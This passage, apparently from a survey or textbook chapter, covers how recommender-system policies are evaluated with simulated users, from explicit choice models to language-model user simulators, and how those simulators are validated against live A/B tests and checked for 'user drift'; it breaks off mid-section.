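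Differences between algorithms are more credible, because every algorithm was tested on the same simulated shoppers. But these simulations could not have answered the question about return rates in the earlier example. Barlacchi and colleagues' simulated customers buy as often as the real ones did, whatever the recommender shows them, and Chaney and colleagues' simulated users choose an item at every step, so they can never leave.

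### How users click

Researchers who let automated accounts follow YouTube's recommendations found that the videos became increasingly extreme. Records of real viewing, however, suggested that people mostly reached such videos by means other than recommendations. In *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*, Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West (2023) reproduced both findings in one simulator, mainly by changing how the simulated users click.

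Their model has 600 users and 600 items on five topics, from far left to far right. The extreme topics appeal strongly to a few users and hardly at all to the rest. At each step, the recommender suggests 20 items that similar users have consumed. When users click at random, someone who starts with one far-right item sees the far-right share of recommendations grow from about 13% to 17% in 20 steps. When users instead click in proportion to how much they value each item, they consume no more extreme material, on average, than they would by choosing from the whole catalogue without a recommender.

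An evaluator who tests a candidate policy on simulated users who click at random could therefore reject it for a harm that real users would mostly avoid. If the simulated users are more discerning than real ones, the evaluator could instead accept a policy that harms real users.

Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) tested the real YouTube recommender with simulated viewers in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*. They took 125 viewing histories from a panel of 87,988 Americans. Of these histories, 93 were heavy in far-right videos and 32 were centrist. Four automated accounts watched the same 60 videos from each history. One account then watched the person's next 60 videos. The other three followed recommendations, with one choosing the top sidebar video each time, one a random sidebar video and one a random homepage video.

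The accounts that followed recommendations watched videos that were less partisan, on average, than those watched by the account that copied the person. The gap was largest for the heaviest far-right viewers. Earlier audits had no account that copied a person, so they could show that recommendations contained partisan videos but not whether the person would have watched more of them anyway.

A second experiment tested how quickly recommendations change when a user's tastes change. Accounts with a far-right viewing history switched to watching a centrist person's videos. Far-right videos had practically disappeared from the sidebar after about 30 videos, but a few remained on the homepage after 90.

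The copied histories do not reflect preference alone, since the real viewers had also seen recommendations and presumably followed some. The study therefore compares relying entirely on the recommender with ordinary use, not with using no recommender. It also covers only desktop viewing after 2019, when YouTube made changes that it said had cut the watch time of borderline content and harmful misinformation by 50% to 70%. Ribeiro and colleagues' model does not demote such content, so its random clickers may be a poor guide to YouTube today.

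### Forecasts and mechanisms

Winecoff and colleagues argue that simulation studies of recommenders are hard to interpret or combine because they define terms differently and few have public code. They compare four studies of filter bubbles, in which people see an ever narrower range of content. Two of the studies attribute filter bubbles to the algorithm's feedback loop and two to users' own preferences. But some measure whether one person's choices narrow over time, and others measure whether different people's choices converge. One of the four measured both and found that recommendations prevented individual narrowing while making different people's choices more alike.

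Simulations are usually defended as a way to explore mechanisms, not to make forecasts. Ribeiro and colleagues compare their model to an "existence proof", which needs only to show that one reasonable set of assumptions can produce both findings. Ekstrand (2021), in *Multiversal Simulacra*, points out that the available data fit many possible worlds, and that simulation can show how a recommender would behave in each.

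Winecoff and colleagues accept that simple models can be valuable. Their example is Thomas Schelling's model of housing segregation, which has few other realistic features but shows that one preference about neighbours is enough to segregate a city. They contrast it with a working scale model of San Francisco Bay that the US Army Corps of Engineers built in the 1950s to test a proposed dam. The engineers needed to know what the dam would do in the real bay, so they calibrated the model's water flows against measurements taken there.

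Someone deciding whether to release a candidate policy is in the engineers' position. The defence is a good reason to keep doing exploratory simulations, but it includes the concession that their results cannot justify a release. Krauth and colleagues likewise warn against inferring from good performance in simulation that a recommender will do well in the real world. An exploratory simulation can reveal a plausible harm, which the evaluator can then measure in tests with real people.

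### Sensitivity analysis

*Sensitivity analysis* means changing the assumptions, running the simulation again and checking whether the conclusion still holds. According to Ekstrand, getting an assumption exactly right matters little if the finding stays much the same across that assumption's plausible range, but the finding is highly tentative if modest changes overturn it. Plotting the outcome against the assumption gives a *response curve*, which becomes more useful if someone measures where the real platform lies on it.

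In the example with two objectives, the evaluator may also be unsure of the return rate under the click objective. The table shows how the break-even point changes with that rate.

| Return rate, click objective | Lifetime clicks, click objective | Return rate that the satisfaction objective needs |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.5 | 88% |
| 90% | 5 | 94% |
| 95% | 10 | 97% |

In every row, the satisfaction objective earns 40% fewer clicks per visit, so it has to reduce the share of users who leave after each visit by 40%. Whether it can achieve that reduction is a better question for the evaluator than whether 94% sounds plausible. If the best ranking change in the platform's history reduced departures by 5%, a simulator that assumes a 50% reduction deserves little trust.

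An evaluator should vary the form of the rules as well as the numbers, because the form can matter as much. This means trying a different choice model, transition rule, retraining schedule and definition of the outcome. Chaney and colleagues report that their results held under other ways of discounting lower positions, and Buhayh and colleagues report that earlier work with SMORES found similar patterns under several rules for switching. But a one-line change to the definition of the outcome reversed the finding about sameness, and researchers may not think of that definition as an assumption.

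### Fitting the rules to logs

Logs can narrow the range of assumptions worth trying. The standard approach, *maximum likelihood*, picks the parameters that make the recorded choices most probable. Suppose one item is worth 1 more than another. If users who see both choose the more valuable item 73% of the time, the softmax rule gives τ = 1. If they choose it 88% of the time, τ = 0.5. The evaluator then checks the fitted model on held-out choices.

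Transition rules are much harder to fit because logs record users' choices but not their tastes. If people who see a lot of politics also click on a lot of it, the feed may have created that taste, or the recommender may have been responding to a taste they already had. Logs of randomly chosen recommendations help distinguish between these explanations.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to learn how preferences change. A neural network estimates a user's current preferences from the lists the user has seen and the choices the user made. An assumed choice model uses these estimates to predict the next choice, and training adjusts the network until the predictions match the logged choices. To test a new policy, the evaluator has it recommend a list, samples a choice from the model, adds both to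 the user's history and repeats.

Nobody can observe real people's preferences directly, so the researchers checked the method on artificial users whose preferences they knew. They trained the network on 7,500 histories of ten steps each. Its estimates were nearly as good as those from a calculation that used the true rules.

They then scored the items users chose under each policy in three ways. The first score uses the users' preferences at the time, which the policy has influenced. The second uses their initial preferences. The third uses the preferences they would have developed under random recommendations, which the researchers treat as an approximation of natural change.

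| Objective | Current preferences | Initial preferences | "Natural" preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term engagement, with a penalty for shifting preferences | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The policy trained for long-term engagement got the most engagement by moving users towards tastes that were easier to satisfy, so an ordinary engagement metric would have ranked it first. But judged by the users' initial preferences, what they ended up choosing had about zero value.

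The experiment cannot show that real recommenders manipulate users, because the researchers deliberately designed the simulation to reward manipulation. The penalised policy's high scores are unsurprising, since its training objective was the sum of the same three scores. Random recommendations are also a debatable standard for natural change, and a policy could be penalised for helping someone discover a lasting love of jazz.

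The researchers also trained policies entirely inside the learned simulator, as a platform would have to do before release. The simulator's estimate of the combined score was 7.17 for the policy without the penalty, against a true value of 3.36, and 15.15 for the penalised policy, against a true value of 15.52. It therefore ranked the two correctly but overestimated the score of the unpenalised, manipulative policy by a factor of about two. This may be partly because a policy trained inside a simulator learns to exploit its errors, so an evaluator should score the policy in a second simulator fitted to different data.

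## Simulating users with language models

The simulations in the previous section represent each item as a few numbers, such as a topic score and a popularity count. These numbers can be the same for a careful explainer on housing law and a misleading one. Because a language model can take the content itself as input, many researchers now use one to simulate the user. A program gives the model a description of a person and a page of recommendations, then prompts it to predict what that person would do next.

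### One session, step by step

Agent4Rec, an early system from 2023, simulated film viewers who had a memory of past choices and went through recommendations page by page. *SimUSER* (2025) added personas inferred from real histories, a memory that links users to items, and thumbnails. Bougie, Marconi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Offline A/B Testing*, then gave each simulated user a daily life. Their system, ContextSim, works like this:

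1. *Persona.* The model reads a few of a real user's past interactions and writes five candidate personas, each with an age, an occupation and scores on five personality traits. A second prompt checks how well each one fits the history, and the program keeps the best.
2. *Memory.* The program loads the user's viewing and rating history, and starts a separate record of feelings such as fatigue and satisfaction.
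3. *Page.* The model receives the recommendations as text, with each item's title, rating and summary.
4. *Choice.* The model marks each item as one to watch or skip, and estimates how tired, curious or bored the user is. It then picks an action from a fixed list, such as clicking, searching, turning the page or leaving, and gives a reason.
5. *New state.* The program carries out the action, adds it to the memory with a short reflection, and shows the next page.

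Steps 3 to 5 repeat until the user leaves. A final prompt can ask how satisfied the user was, from 1 to 10.

Language models tend to keep exploring after a real person would have left. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Recommender System Evaluation*, deal with this in their system, A/B Agent, by charging every action to a fatigue budget:

$$\text{cost} = C\left(\phi_{\max} - \frac{(\iota-\iota_{\min})(\phi_{\max}-\phi_{\min})}{\iota_{\max}-\iota_{\min}}\right)$$

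Here $C$ is the action's base cost and $\iota$ is the user's interest in the current page. The multiplier in brackets falls from $\phi_{\max}$ on the dullest page to $\phi_{\min}$ on the most interesting one.

In the invented session below, the persona is a 34-year-old tenant with ten minutes to spare on an evening train. She starts with a budget of 20. Interest runs from 1 to 5, and the multiplier runs from 2 down to 1.

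| Page | Interest | Action and stated reason | Cost | Budget left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political argument, friend's photograph, housing explainer | 3 | Opens the explainer, because her lease ends soon | 4 × 1.5 = 6 | 14 |
| The explainer | 5 | Reads it and answers "yes" to the survey, because it covered her situation | 8 × 1 = 8 | 6 |
| Two more arguments and an advertisement | 1 | Turns the page, because nothing interests her | 2 × 2 = 4 | 2 |
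| Celebrity news | 1 | Leaves, because she is tired | – | – |

The log in the earlier example had no reward for the explainer, but this session provides one. To compare two policies, the evaluator runs the same personas through both feeds and averages the results.

The session's length, however, depends partly on numbers the designer chose. With a budget of 40, the same user could have continued for several more pages under the same policy. Zhang and colleagues gave simulated users low, medium or high activity levels, and the users' average clicks rose from 3.2 to 4.0 to 5.8. This shows that the setting changes how often simulated users click, but not how often real people do. To measure time spent, an evaluator would first have to fit such settings to real sessions.

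### Prompting and training

The easiest way to make a simulator is to prompt an existing model with a persona and a few examples. Training a model on real sessions takes more work, but the trained model predicts people's actions better. The table shows results on OPeRA, a dataset of real shopping sessions that includes survey answers and the shoppers' own reasons for their actions. A prediction counts as correct only if every detail matches, such as the product clicked or the exact words typed into the search box.

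| Simulator | Method | Next actions predicted exactly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 with a persona | Prompting | 21.5% |
| GPT-4.1 without a persona | Prompting | 22.1% |
| SimUSER | Prompting, with memory | 24.2% |
| ContextSim | Training a much smaller model | 35.4% |
| AlignUSER | Training a much smaller model | 51.5% |

Removing the persona did not worsen GPT-4.1's performance, which suggests that a description of a person does little by itself to make a model act like that person. Some of the trained models' advantage may come from learning how the site and its shoppers behave in general, since the prompted models had no such training. Even AlignUSER gets almost half of the actions wrong, although a simulator can get individual actions wrong and still get the averages right.

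*AlignUSER* (Bougie, Marconi and colleagues, 2026), from the same group as ContextSim, trains a language model on two tasks. In the first, the model is given a page and an action and has to predict the next page. It learns, for example, that an empty search returns no results. In the second, it generates three plausible actions that the real shopper did not take, is shown where each would have led, and writes an explanation of why the shopper's own choice was better. It is then trained to produce both the explanation and the choice. Because the model already has the shopper's choice when it writes these explanations, they may be rationalisations.

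ContextSim also trains on explanations of choices, written after the choices were made. Without this training, its accuracy at recognising which films a user had watched fell only from 82.4% to 81.2%, but the share of steps where GPT-4o judged the reasoning and action consistent with the persona fell from 84.1% to 46.4%. Because the training improved coherence far more than accuracy, a convincing explanation is poor evidence that a prediction is correct.

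Wei, Guo and colleagues (2025) note in *Mirroring Users* that most public datasets for training user simulators record what people chose but not what else was on the page. They therefore place the real choice among 2 to 12 other items, some random and some similar to the user's past choices. A model trained on such lists learns to pick out the real choice from the added items, which may not be how people choose from a real feed. In a preliminary test, training on 1,024 examples greatly improved a small model's predictions, but two larger models without such training did better on news.

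In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reward a simulator when a judge model cannot distinguish its response from the real user's. This gives credit for other things the user might plausibly have said, not just the recorded answer, but it also makes the result depend on which responses the judge accepts as plausible.

### On-policy trajectory distillation

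Ordinary fine-tuning has a weakness. In training, the model continues from the words of a recorded response, but in use it continues from its own words, and an early slip can take it into text unlike anything it has practised on. Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *UserArena*, address this with *on-policy trajectory distillation*, in which a "student" model practises on its own output and a "teacher" model corrects it. Their data are 64,729 shopping sessions from a large Asian online store. The training has four steps:

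1. A large language model reads a complete session and summarises what the shopper wanted, including preferences, worries and criteria for comparing products. The summary omits specific products, exact prices and the outcome, so that it cannot serve as an answer key.
2. The student sees one page from the session and the history up to that point, but not the summary. It writes a short reason and an action.
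3. The teacher, which does see the summary, goes through the student's response and gives the probability of every possible next word at each point.
4. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. A second term in the training objective keeps the student close to what the shopper really did.

The student will not have the summary in use, so the method limits how much the summary can influence the teacher. Let $q_0$ be the teacher's probabilities without the summary and $q_1$ its probabilities with it. The student's target is a blend of the two:

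$$q_\lambda \propto q_0^{\,1-\lambda}\, q_1^{\,\lambda}$$

The method uses the largest λ that keeps the blend within a fixed Kullback–Leibler divergence of $q_0$. Suppose the next word decides whether the shopper buys now or compares another product. The teacher gives "compare" a probability of 50% without the summary and 90% with it. A 90% target would have a divergence of 0.37. If the limit is 0.131, λ is about 0.5 and the target is 75%.

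Zhao and colleagues report that this produced the most faithful simulator overall on their own benchmark. But the student trains on only one response at a time, always starting from a page that a real shopper reached and never from one that its own earlier mistakes would have led to, so errors could still build up over a long session.

### Adding pictures and daily life

A simulator that processes only text cannot reproduce a user's response to a misleading thumbnail. A/B Agent therefore shows film posters to the model, first on a home page with brief details and then on a page about the chosen film. The agent can also search its memory for posters similar to the current one.

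Zhang and colleagues tested whether the posters mattered by removing them and comparing how useful the simulated clicks were as extra training data for eight recommenders. Clicks simulated with posters helped more for seven of the eight. The differences were small, at most 0.004 in AUC (a measure of how well a model ranks clicked items above others, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). This evidence is indirect, because simulated clicks can be useful for training even if the simulated users do not respond to posters as people do.

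ContextSim generates a daily schedule for each user in half-hour slots, based on factors such as the weather, the user's mood and the day of the week. It then determines when the user would open the app, for what purpose and with how much time or money. Without this daily-life simulation, the correlation between simulated and real activity at different times of day fell from 0.94 to 0.31, while the typical error in predicted film ratings rose only from 0.45 to 0.49 stars.

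Daily life therefore seems to affect when people use a recommender much more than what they like. Someone testing whether a policy reduces late-night scrolling would need to simulate it, but someone comparing two lists of films might not. The model also invents these circumstances, so they can be wrong. When another model compared them with shoppers' survey answers, 55% to 72% matched fully, depending on the type, and 7% to 13% contradicted the answers.

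### Asking which list a user would prefer

Bonin, Heuillet and Durand (2025), in *Offline A/B Testing of Slate Recommendation Systems with LLMs*, use a method that takes less computation than simulating sessions. They give a language model a user's past choices and two lists of ten items, and ask which list the user would prefer. Language models often favour whichever option comes first, so they ask six times, three times in each order, and take the majority answer, counting a 3–3 split as a tie. A statistical model then turns the wins and ties over all users into a score for each recommender.

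Comparing two policies takes six short calls per user, so comparing all 15 pairs of six policies takes 90. The method needs no record of how often the old policy showed each item, so it can be used to evaluate lists with little support in the log. However, it needs readable descriptions of the items, and it cannot show whether people would leave, come back or change their habits.

Bonin and colleagues check whether the judge is consistent as well as accurate. It should call two identical lists a tie, reverse its verdict when the lists swap places, and rank A above C if it ranks A above B and B above C. These checks matter because the model with the highest agreement with scores computed from the logs, 66%, also readily picked a winner between two identical lists.

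Bonin and colleagues tested the judge and two off-policy estimators on six recommenders for playlists and news. They compared each method's rankings with those from a reference score computed from logged data, varying the score's weights on accuracy and diversity. The estimators' rankings agreed well with the reference when the score measured accuracy (τ of 0.8 and 1.0), but were negatively correlated with it when the score emphasised diversity (−0.4 and −0.2). The judge's τ stayed between 0 and 0.4. They present this stability as an advantage, but a judge that ranked recommenders at random would also be stable, with a τ of around 0. None of these correlations was statistically significant.

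The judge was right less often when the two lists' scores were further apart, with correlations between −0.50 and −0.69. This is hard to explain, since a good judge should find such pairs easier, but Bonin and colleagues take it as a sign of reliability.

They propose using the method as a screen after off-policy evaluation, to select candidates for live testing, and call it "not a replacement for A/B testing". Even in this more modest role, wrong rejections would go unnoticed. Until someone checks the judge's verdicts against real people's preferences, it is safer to use the method to add candidates to the shortlist than to remove them.

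### A simulated social platform

The simulators described so far model one user at a time. In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) put 500 simulated users on a small social network where they could post, repost and follow one another. Each persona was based on a respondent to a large American election survey, with a job and hobbies added by a language model. GPT-4o-mini made the users' decisions.

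At each of 10,000 steps, the program picked a user at random. The user could write a post about one of ten news headlines, repost something or follow someone. Each timeline had ten posts, five from accounts the user followed and five from strangers. The program favoured popular posts when choosing the five from strangers.

Over five runs, the network developed three familiar problems. About 92% of follow links connected users on the same political side. The top 10% of users had 75% to 80% of all followers, and the Gini coefficient was 0.83 for followers and 0.94 for reposts. More partisan users had slightly more followers, though the correlation was only 0.11.

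Larooij and Törnberg then tested six changes, in more extreme forms than a real platform would probably adopt. The first four affected only posts from strangers.

| Change | Improvements | Other effects |
|---|---|---|
| Show newest posts first | Attention much less concentrated (Gini of 0.51 for followers, 0.73 for reposts) | Partisan users gained more influence; political separation did not fall |
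| Favour posts with few reposts | Attention somewhat less concentrated | No measurable effect on separation or partisan influence |
| Favour posts from the other political side | Very little | Users still engaged mostly with their own side |
| Favour posts that show empathy and reasoning | Links across political sides rose from about 8% to 13%; partisan users lost much of their advantage | Attention slightly more concentrated |
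| Hide follower and repost counts | Very little | Users followed and reposted more |
| Hide biographies | Very little | Attention slightly more concentrated |

No change fixed all three problems, and the chronological feed and the empathy ranking each made one of them worse. Larooij and Törnberg trace the problems to a loop in which people repost what provokes them, strangers see the reposts, and some follow the original posters. They conclude that the causes may lie in the architecture of social media, because the problems appeared without recommendation algorithms.

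That conclusion goes too far, because the basic version already had a simple recommender, which filled half of every timeline with popular posts by strangers. Replacing it with chronological order sharply reduced the inequality in followers, so the ranking caused much of that inequality. The argument is stronger for political separation, which persisted under every ranking. But the separation could also come from the language model, which may portray Democrats and Republicans as more tribal than they are. Two other models gave the same general pattern on the basic platform, but the main results for the six changes come from GPT-4o-mini alone.

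In a simulation, a quirk of the model can also look like an effect of the platform's design. Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, gave 13,835 simulated users feeds of 40 real posts and tried several ways to raise engagement with reliable news. In ordinary feeds, news received 1.1% of users' actions. Adding two news posts raised this to 7.6%, and adding four raised it to 12.0%. Attributing two news posts to celebrities raised it to 15.0%, and moving two to the top of the feed raised it to 40.8%.

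In the ordinary feeds, 70% of the model's actions went to the first three posts. Real people also pay more attention to the top of a feed, but they scroll, whereas the model receives all 40 posts in one long prompt. Li and colleagues warn that the effect of moving news up may therefore partly reflect how language models process long inputs. They suggest separating a post's rank in the feed from its place in the prompt to measure how much of the effect comes from each.

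### Compared with explicit models

The main advantage of a language model is that it can respond to content that no log covers. But most of the evidence for this comes from well-known films, books and games, which may be described in the model's training data. The ContextSim paper reports occasional invented judgments, including about rare and recently added items, which a new objective may promote.

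Simulated users can also give reasons for their actions. *Autonomous Information Seeking* (2026) lists this observability among four qualities for comparing simulators, along with fidelity, controllability and calibration. An evaluator could read the reasons given by every simulated user who left in the first minute and find, for instance, that the candidate policy keeps repeating one subject. The reasons may be rationalisations, but the evaluator can check the recommendation lists for the repetition.

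A language model's assumptions are harder to find than those of an explicit simulator, where someone has written down each one and can change it. In ContextSim, a pack of Neutrogena make-up wipes received 468 likes, but 332 when Bougie and colleagues changed only the brand name to the invented "Neutrovia". Real shoppers may well trust a familiar brand, but nobody decided how large the effect should be in the simulation. In a test of news feeds, the model would have similar associations with every newspaper and politician.

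The choice of model matters too. The table shows how often A/B Agent's simulated users clicked on films from a random recommender and from DeepFM, a standard neural network.

| Model playing the user | Random | DeepFM | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.3% | 44.5% | 1.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8.7% | 28.9% | 3.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29.1% | 54.2% | 1.9 |

All three models rank the study's five film recommenders in the same order, but they give different estimates of how much better the best one is. A simulated improvement of 20% is therefore weak evidence of how large the real improvement would be.

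Finally, language models are expensive to run. Bougie and colleagues estimate that 1,000 interactions, run one after another, take SimUSER about ten hours and cost $16 to $21. ContextSim needs 1.3 hours on four graphics processors, at $13 to $16. At ContextSim's rate, testing two policies on 10,000 users who take 20 actions each would cost $5,200 to $6,400 and take about three weeks on the four processors. An explicit simulator could cheaply repeat such a test many times with different assumptions.

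Sensitivity analysis therefore has to be selective. An evaluator can repeat the comparison on a small sample of users with a model from another company, reworded personas and a shuffled order of posts in the prompt. If any of these variations alters which policy wins, a larger simulation with the original settings will only estimate the same unreliable result more precisely.

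## Checking that a simulator predicts real effects

A simulator can help an evaluator choose between policies only if the effects it predicts resemble the effects on real users, a property called *predictive validity*. Most published checks test whether simulated users behave like real ones under the policy that produced the logs, which is easier to measure. *Autonomous Information Seeking* lists the calibration of user simulation as an unresolved issue. Among the papers on recommendation agents that it surveys, the share about simulators rose from 13.3% in 2024 to 24.7% in 2025.

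### Five levels of realism

Zhao and colleagues check simulators at five levels, numbered 0 to 4, in their shopping benchmark UserArena. Some checks use *replay*, where the simulator receives a page that a real shopper reached and predicts what the shopper did next. Others use *rollout*, where the simulator acts freely until the session ends, so an early mistake can affect everything after it.

The table compares two simulators built on the same small language model. One was trained with on-policy trajectory distillation, the researchers' own method. The other, Customer-R1, was trained with reinforcement learning and receives the shopper's profile and recent purchases as input.

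| Level | What the simulator has to get right | Measure | Distillation | Customer-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Actions that the site can carry out | Valid actions in rollout | 97.1% | 98.7% |
| 1 | The shopper's next action | Exact matches in replay, averaged over types of action | 32.0% | 31.1% |
| 2 | How a session unfolds | Error in the average number of actions | 1.7 | 2.9 |
| 3 | Differences between groups of shoppers | Similarity to the real groups, where 1 is perfect | 0.87 | 0.74 |
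| 4 | Total outcomes | Error in the click rate | 0.3 points | 2.3 points |

Without level 3, a simulator could match the totals by using thousands of copies of the average shopper. Zhao and colleagues group shoppers by how active they are, how readily they buy and how many product categories they browse. They then compare each group's simulated and real sessions on eight features, including length, prices and purchases.

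These groups are based on shopping habits, not age, language or education. *Verifiable User Simulation for Search and Recommendation Systems* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that language models respond differently, and sometimes with bias, depending on a user's background. An evaluator who has set limits on harm for particular groups therefore needs to check the simulator on those groups too.

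Zhao and colleagues also tested whether people could tell simulated sessions from real ones. Three annotators compared 200 pairs of simulated and real sessions for each of four simulators. For the distilled simulator, they correctly picked out the simulated session in 38.7% of judgments, wrongly picked the real one in 26.3% and were unsure in the remaining 35.0%. For Customer-R1, they were unsure in 47.0%. Simulated sessions can evidently look convincing, but the annotators did not judge how a shopper would react to a different ranking.

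### Why matching averages is not enough

A simulator can match average behaviour under the old policy and still mispredict the effect of a new one. The numbers in this invented example are click rates.

| | Old policy | New policy | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 5.0% | 6.0% | +1.0 points |
| Simulator A | 5.0% | 5.1% | +0.1 points |
| Simulator B | 8.0% | 9.0% | +1.0 points |

Simulator A appears perfect when compared with the old logs, but it misses nine tenths of the improvement. Simulator B clicks far too often under both policies, but its errors cancel when one policy's click rate is subtracted from the other's. A model could end up like A if it learned that shoppers click on about one item in twenty but not what makes them click. It would then click at about that rate on any list.

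UserArena shows that a simulator with a smaller click-rate error can be worse at predicting the effect of a ranking change. Customer-R1 had the second-smallest click-rate error of the nine simulators in the single-session tests, but it reproduced only 19% of the effect of a real ranking change. STA, a simulator that takes screenshots as input, reproduced 30% of the effect, although its click-rate error was 10.8 points, almost five times as large as Customer-R1's.

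### One production A/B test

Those percentages come from comparing the simulators with an A/B test that the online store had already run on two ranking policies. Zhao and colleagues tested each policy on 5,000 simulated users, with the same users and product catalogue for every simulator. They measured the number of clicks divided by the number of times products appeared on screen. They then divided the simulated effect by the live effect, so a perfect simulator would score 1.

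| Simulator | Training on shopping sessions | Simulated effect ÷ live effect |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation | Yes | 0.713 |
| STA | Yes | 0.297 |
| Customer-R1 | Yes | 0.191 |
| Shop-R1 | Yes | 0.162 |
| AlignUSER | Yes | 0.020 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | No | 0.004 |
| GPT-6-Sol | No | 1.576 |
| GPT-6-Luna | No | 2.154 |

The distilled simulator is a trained version of Qwen3.5-2B, which hardly reacted to the policy change before training. Training on real sessions can therefore make a small model much more responsive, but the other four trained simulators still missed at least 70% of the effect.

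The two GPT-6 models predicted effects that were too large. GPT-6-Sol was still the second most accurate simulator, ahead of four trained on shopping data, but GPT-6-Luna was less accurate than a prediction of no effect.

Whether an overestimate matters depends on the decision. An evaluator using GPT-6-Luna's predictions would have picked the policy with more clicks, which is enough for deciding what to test next. The overestimate would mislead someone deciding whether the extra clicks are worth a small rise in complaints. If the model always doubled the true effect, the evaluator could halve its predictions, but one A/B test cannot show whether it always does.

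The results also offer weak evidence about which levels are worth checking. Ranking the five trained simulators by the accuracy of their session lengths in the single-session tests gave the same order as ranking them by how much of the live effect they reproduced. Ranking them by similarity to real groups also gave this order, but ranking them by next-action accuracy or click rate did not. The matches could easily be luck, because there were only five simulators and several measures. In the tests that followed shoppers over several visits, neither session length nor similarity to real groups gave exactly the same order as the live effect.

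The comparison has serious limits. It covers one pair of policies and one click measure at one store, and the researchers, some of whom work for Alibaba, were testing their own method. They report neither confidence intervals nor the size of the live effect, so it is hard to tell how much chance contributed to the results. Suppose each simulated user saw 50 products and clicked on 5% of them. The difference in click rate between the two groups would have a standard error of about 0.06 percentage points. If the live effect were 0.1 points, the ratio in the table would have a standard error of about 0.6, more than the gap between the best simulator and the runner-up among the trained ones. Running the same simulated users through both policies would remove some of this noise.

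### Fifty-five tests on a food platform

AlignUSER did much better in an earlier evaluation by its developers. Bougie and colleagues used 55 past A/B tests from a large food recommendation platform, each comparing several recommendation strategies. The main outcome was the average number of pages users visited. They simulated every strategy and calculated the rank correlation between simulated and real outcomes, which measures how similarly the two order the strategies. AlignUSER+, a version with a more elaborate memory, had a significantly higher correlation than the other simulators.

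Bougie and colleagues ran the same kind of evaluation on ContextSim, again with 55 tests from a food platform, and it outperformed the alternatives. They created one simulated user for each real user in a test, using only information from before the test began so that behaviour under the new policy would not leak into the simulated user's memory.

Several differences between the tests could explain why AlignUSER did well on the food platform but reproduced only 2% of the effect in UserArena. Zhao and colleagues rebuilt it on a model with about 2 billion parameters, whereas the original used one with 8 billion. The website and the outcome measured were also different. The low figure is therefore weak evidence against the original system, but it shows that a simulator's good record may not carry over to another model and site.

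The two evaluations also measure different things, because a rank correlation depends on the order of the effects but not their size. If three policies raise page visits by 1%, 2% and 3%, a simulator that predicts increases of 0.02%, 0.04% and 0.06% has a perfect rank correlation, even though each predicted increase is only 2% of the real one.

A rank correlation can even be high when the simulator ranks the worse policy higher in every test. Suppose that in one test, real users visit 4.0 pages under the old policy and 4.2 under the new one. In a second test, with more active users, the figures are 6.0 and 6.3. A simulator predicts 4.1 and 3.9 for the first test and 6.2 and 5.9 for the second. It gets both comparisons wrong, but its rank correlation over the four values is 0.6 because it correctly predicts more visits in the second test than in the first. With 55 such tests, each covering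 a non-overlapping range of page visits, the correlation would be above 0.99.

Bougie and colleagues do not make clear whether they pooled the tests in this way or ranked the strategies within each test. An evaluator should correlate the *differences* between policies, so that correctly predicting which groups of users are more active does not raise the correlation.

Page visits are also hard to interpret on a food platform, since a person may visit more pages because the dishes look good or because none of them look appealing.

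The ContextSim paper has other, more direct evidence. Bougie and colleagues used simulators to choose settings for a live recommender, then recorded what happened after deployment.

| How the researchers chose the settings | Share of items viewed | Items liked | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing settings | 0.521 | 5.44 | 3.82 |
| Best nDCG on logged data | 0.535 | 5.52 | 3.86 |
| Best result with SimUSER | 0.561 | 5.80 | 4.09 |
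| Best result with ContextSim | 0.589 | 6.12 | 4.24 |

This is closer to how an evaluator would use a simulator, because the choice came before the live result. But the researchers report no confidence intervals for these figures and do not say that they assigned users to the settings at random, so a change in audience or season could explain part of the difference.

A weaker kind of validation compares a simulator with offline scores. *SimUSER* reports that simulated reactions ranked three film recommenders in the same order as nDCG computed from real ratings. This shows that the simulator can reproduce nDCG's ranking, but nDCG often disagrees with live results, so agreeing with it doesn't show that the simulator predicts them.

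### When the simulated person changes with the feed

Even a simulator whose users react realistically can estimate an effect wrongly if the two policies being compared end up with different simulated people. In *The Illusion of Intervention*, Lin, Yun and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Carnegie Mellon University (2026) call this problem *user drift*. In their example, two health-coaching chatbots each talk to a simulated 30-year-old man. One chatbot uses technical language about exercise, so the language model simulating the man starts to play a serious athlete. The other speaks more generally, and the model plays someone less active. If the second man is more satisfied, that may be because he is easier to please rather than because his chatbot is better.

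In a real experiment, the treatment cannot change who the participants were beforehand. A language model, however, fills in missing details about a person from everything in its prompt, including the treatment. In its training data, people's traits influence what they read and whom they talk to, so the treatment is a clue to those traits. Lin and colleagues therefore argue that a simulated experiment resembles an observational study, in which different kinds of people choose different treatments. In words, their equation is:

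*simulated effect = effect on the same people + difference caused by simulating different people*

Suppose 30% of a platform's users follow housing policy closely. Under the old feed, 50% of these keen users and 10% of everyone else say in a survey that they want more posts like the ones they saw. A new feed with more housing explainers raises both figures by 5 points. The real satisfaction rate across all users therefore rises from 22% to 27%.

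Now suppose the persona does not mention housing policy. Under the old feed, the language model simulates a keen user 30% of the time, which is correct. Under the new feed, the explainers lead it to simulate a keen user 60% of the time. The simulated satisfaction rate rises from 22% to 39%. Only 5 of those 17 points are an effect of the feed on users, and the other 12 come from the larger share of keen users in the simulation.

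### Testing for drift

Lin and colleagues test for drift with *negative controls*, which are questions whose answers the treatment should not affect. In the housing example, the evaluator could ask simulated users whether they regularly read about housing policy last year. A feed seen today cannot change whether they did, so if the answers differ between the two feeds, the simulated users differ in more than the feed they saw.

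The researchers measure the gap with the *total variation distance* (TVD), which runs from 0 for identical sets of answers to 1 for sets with no overlap:

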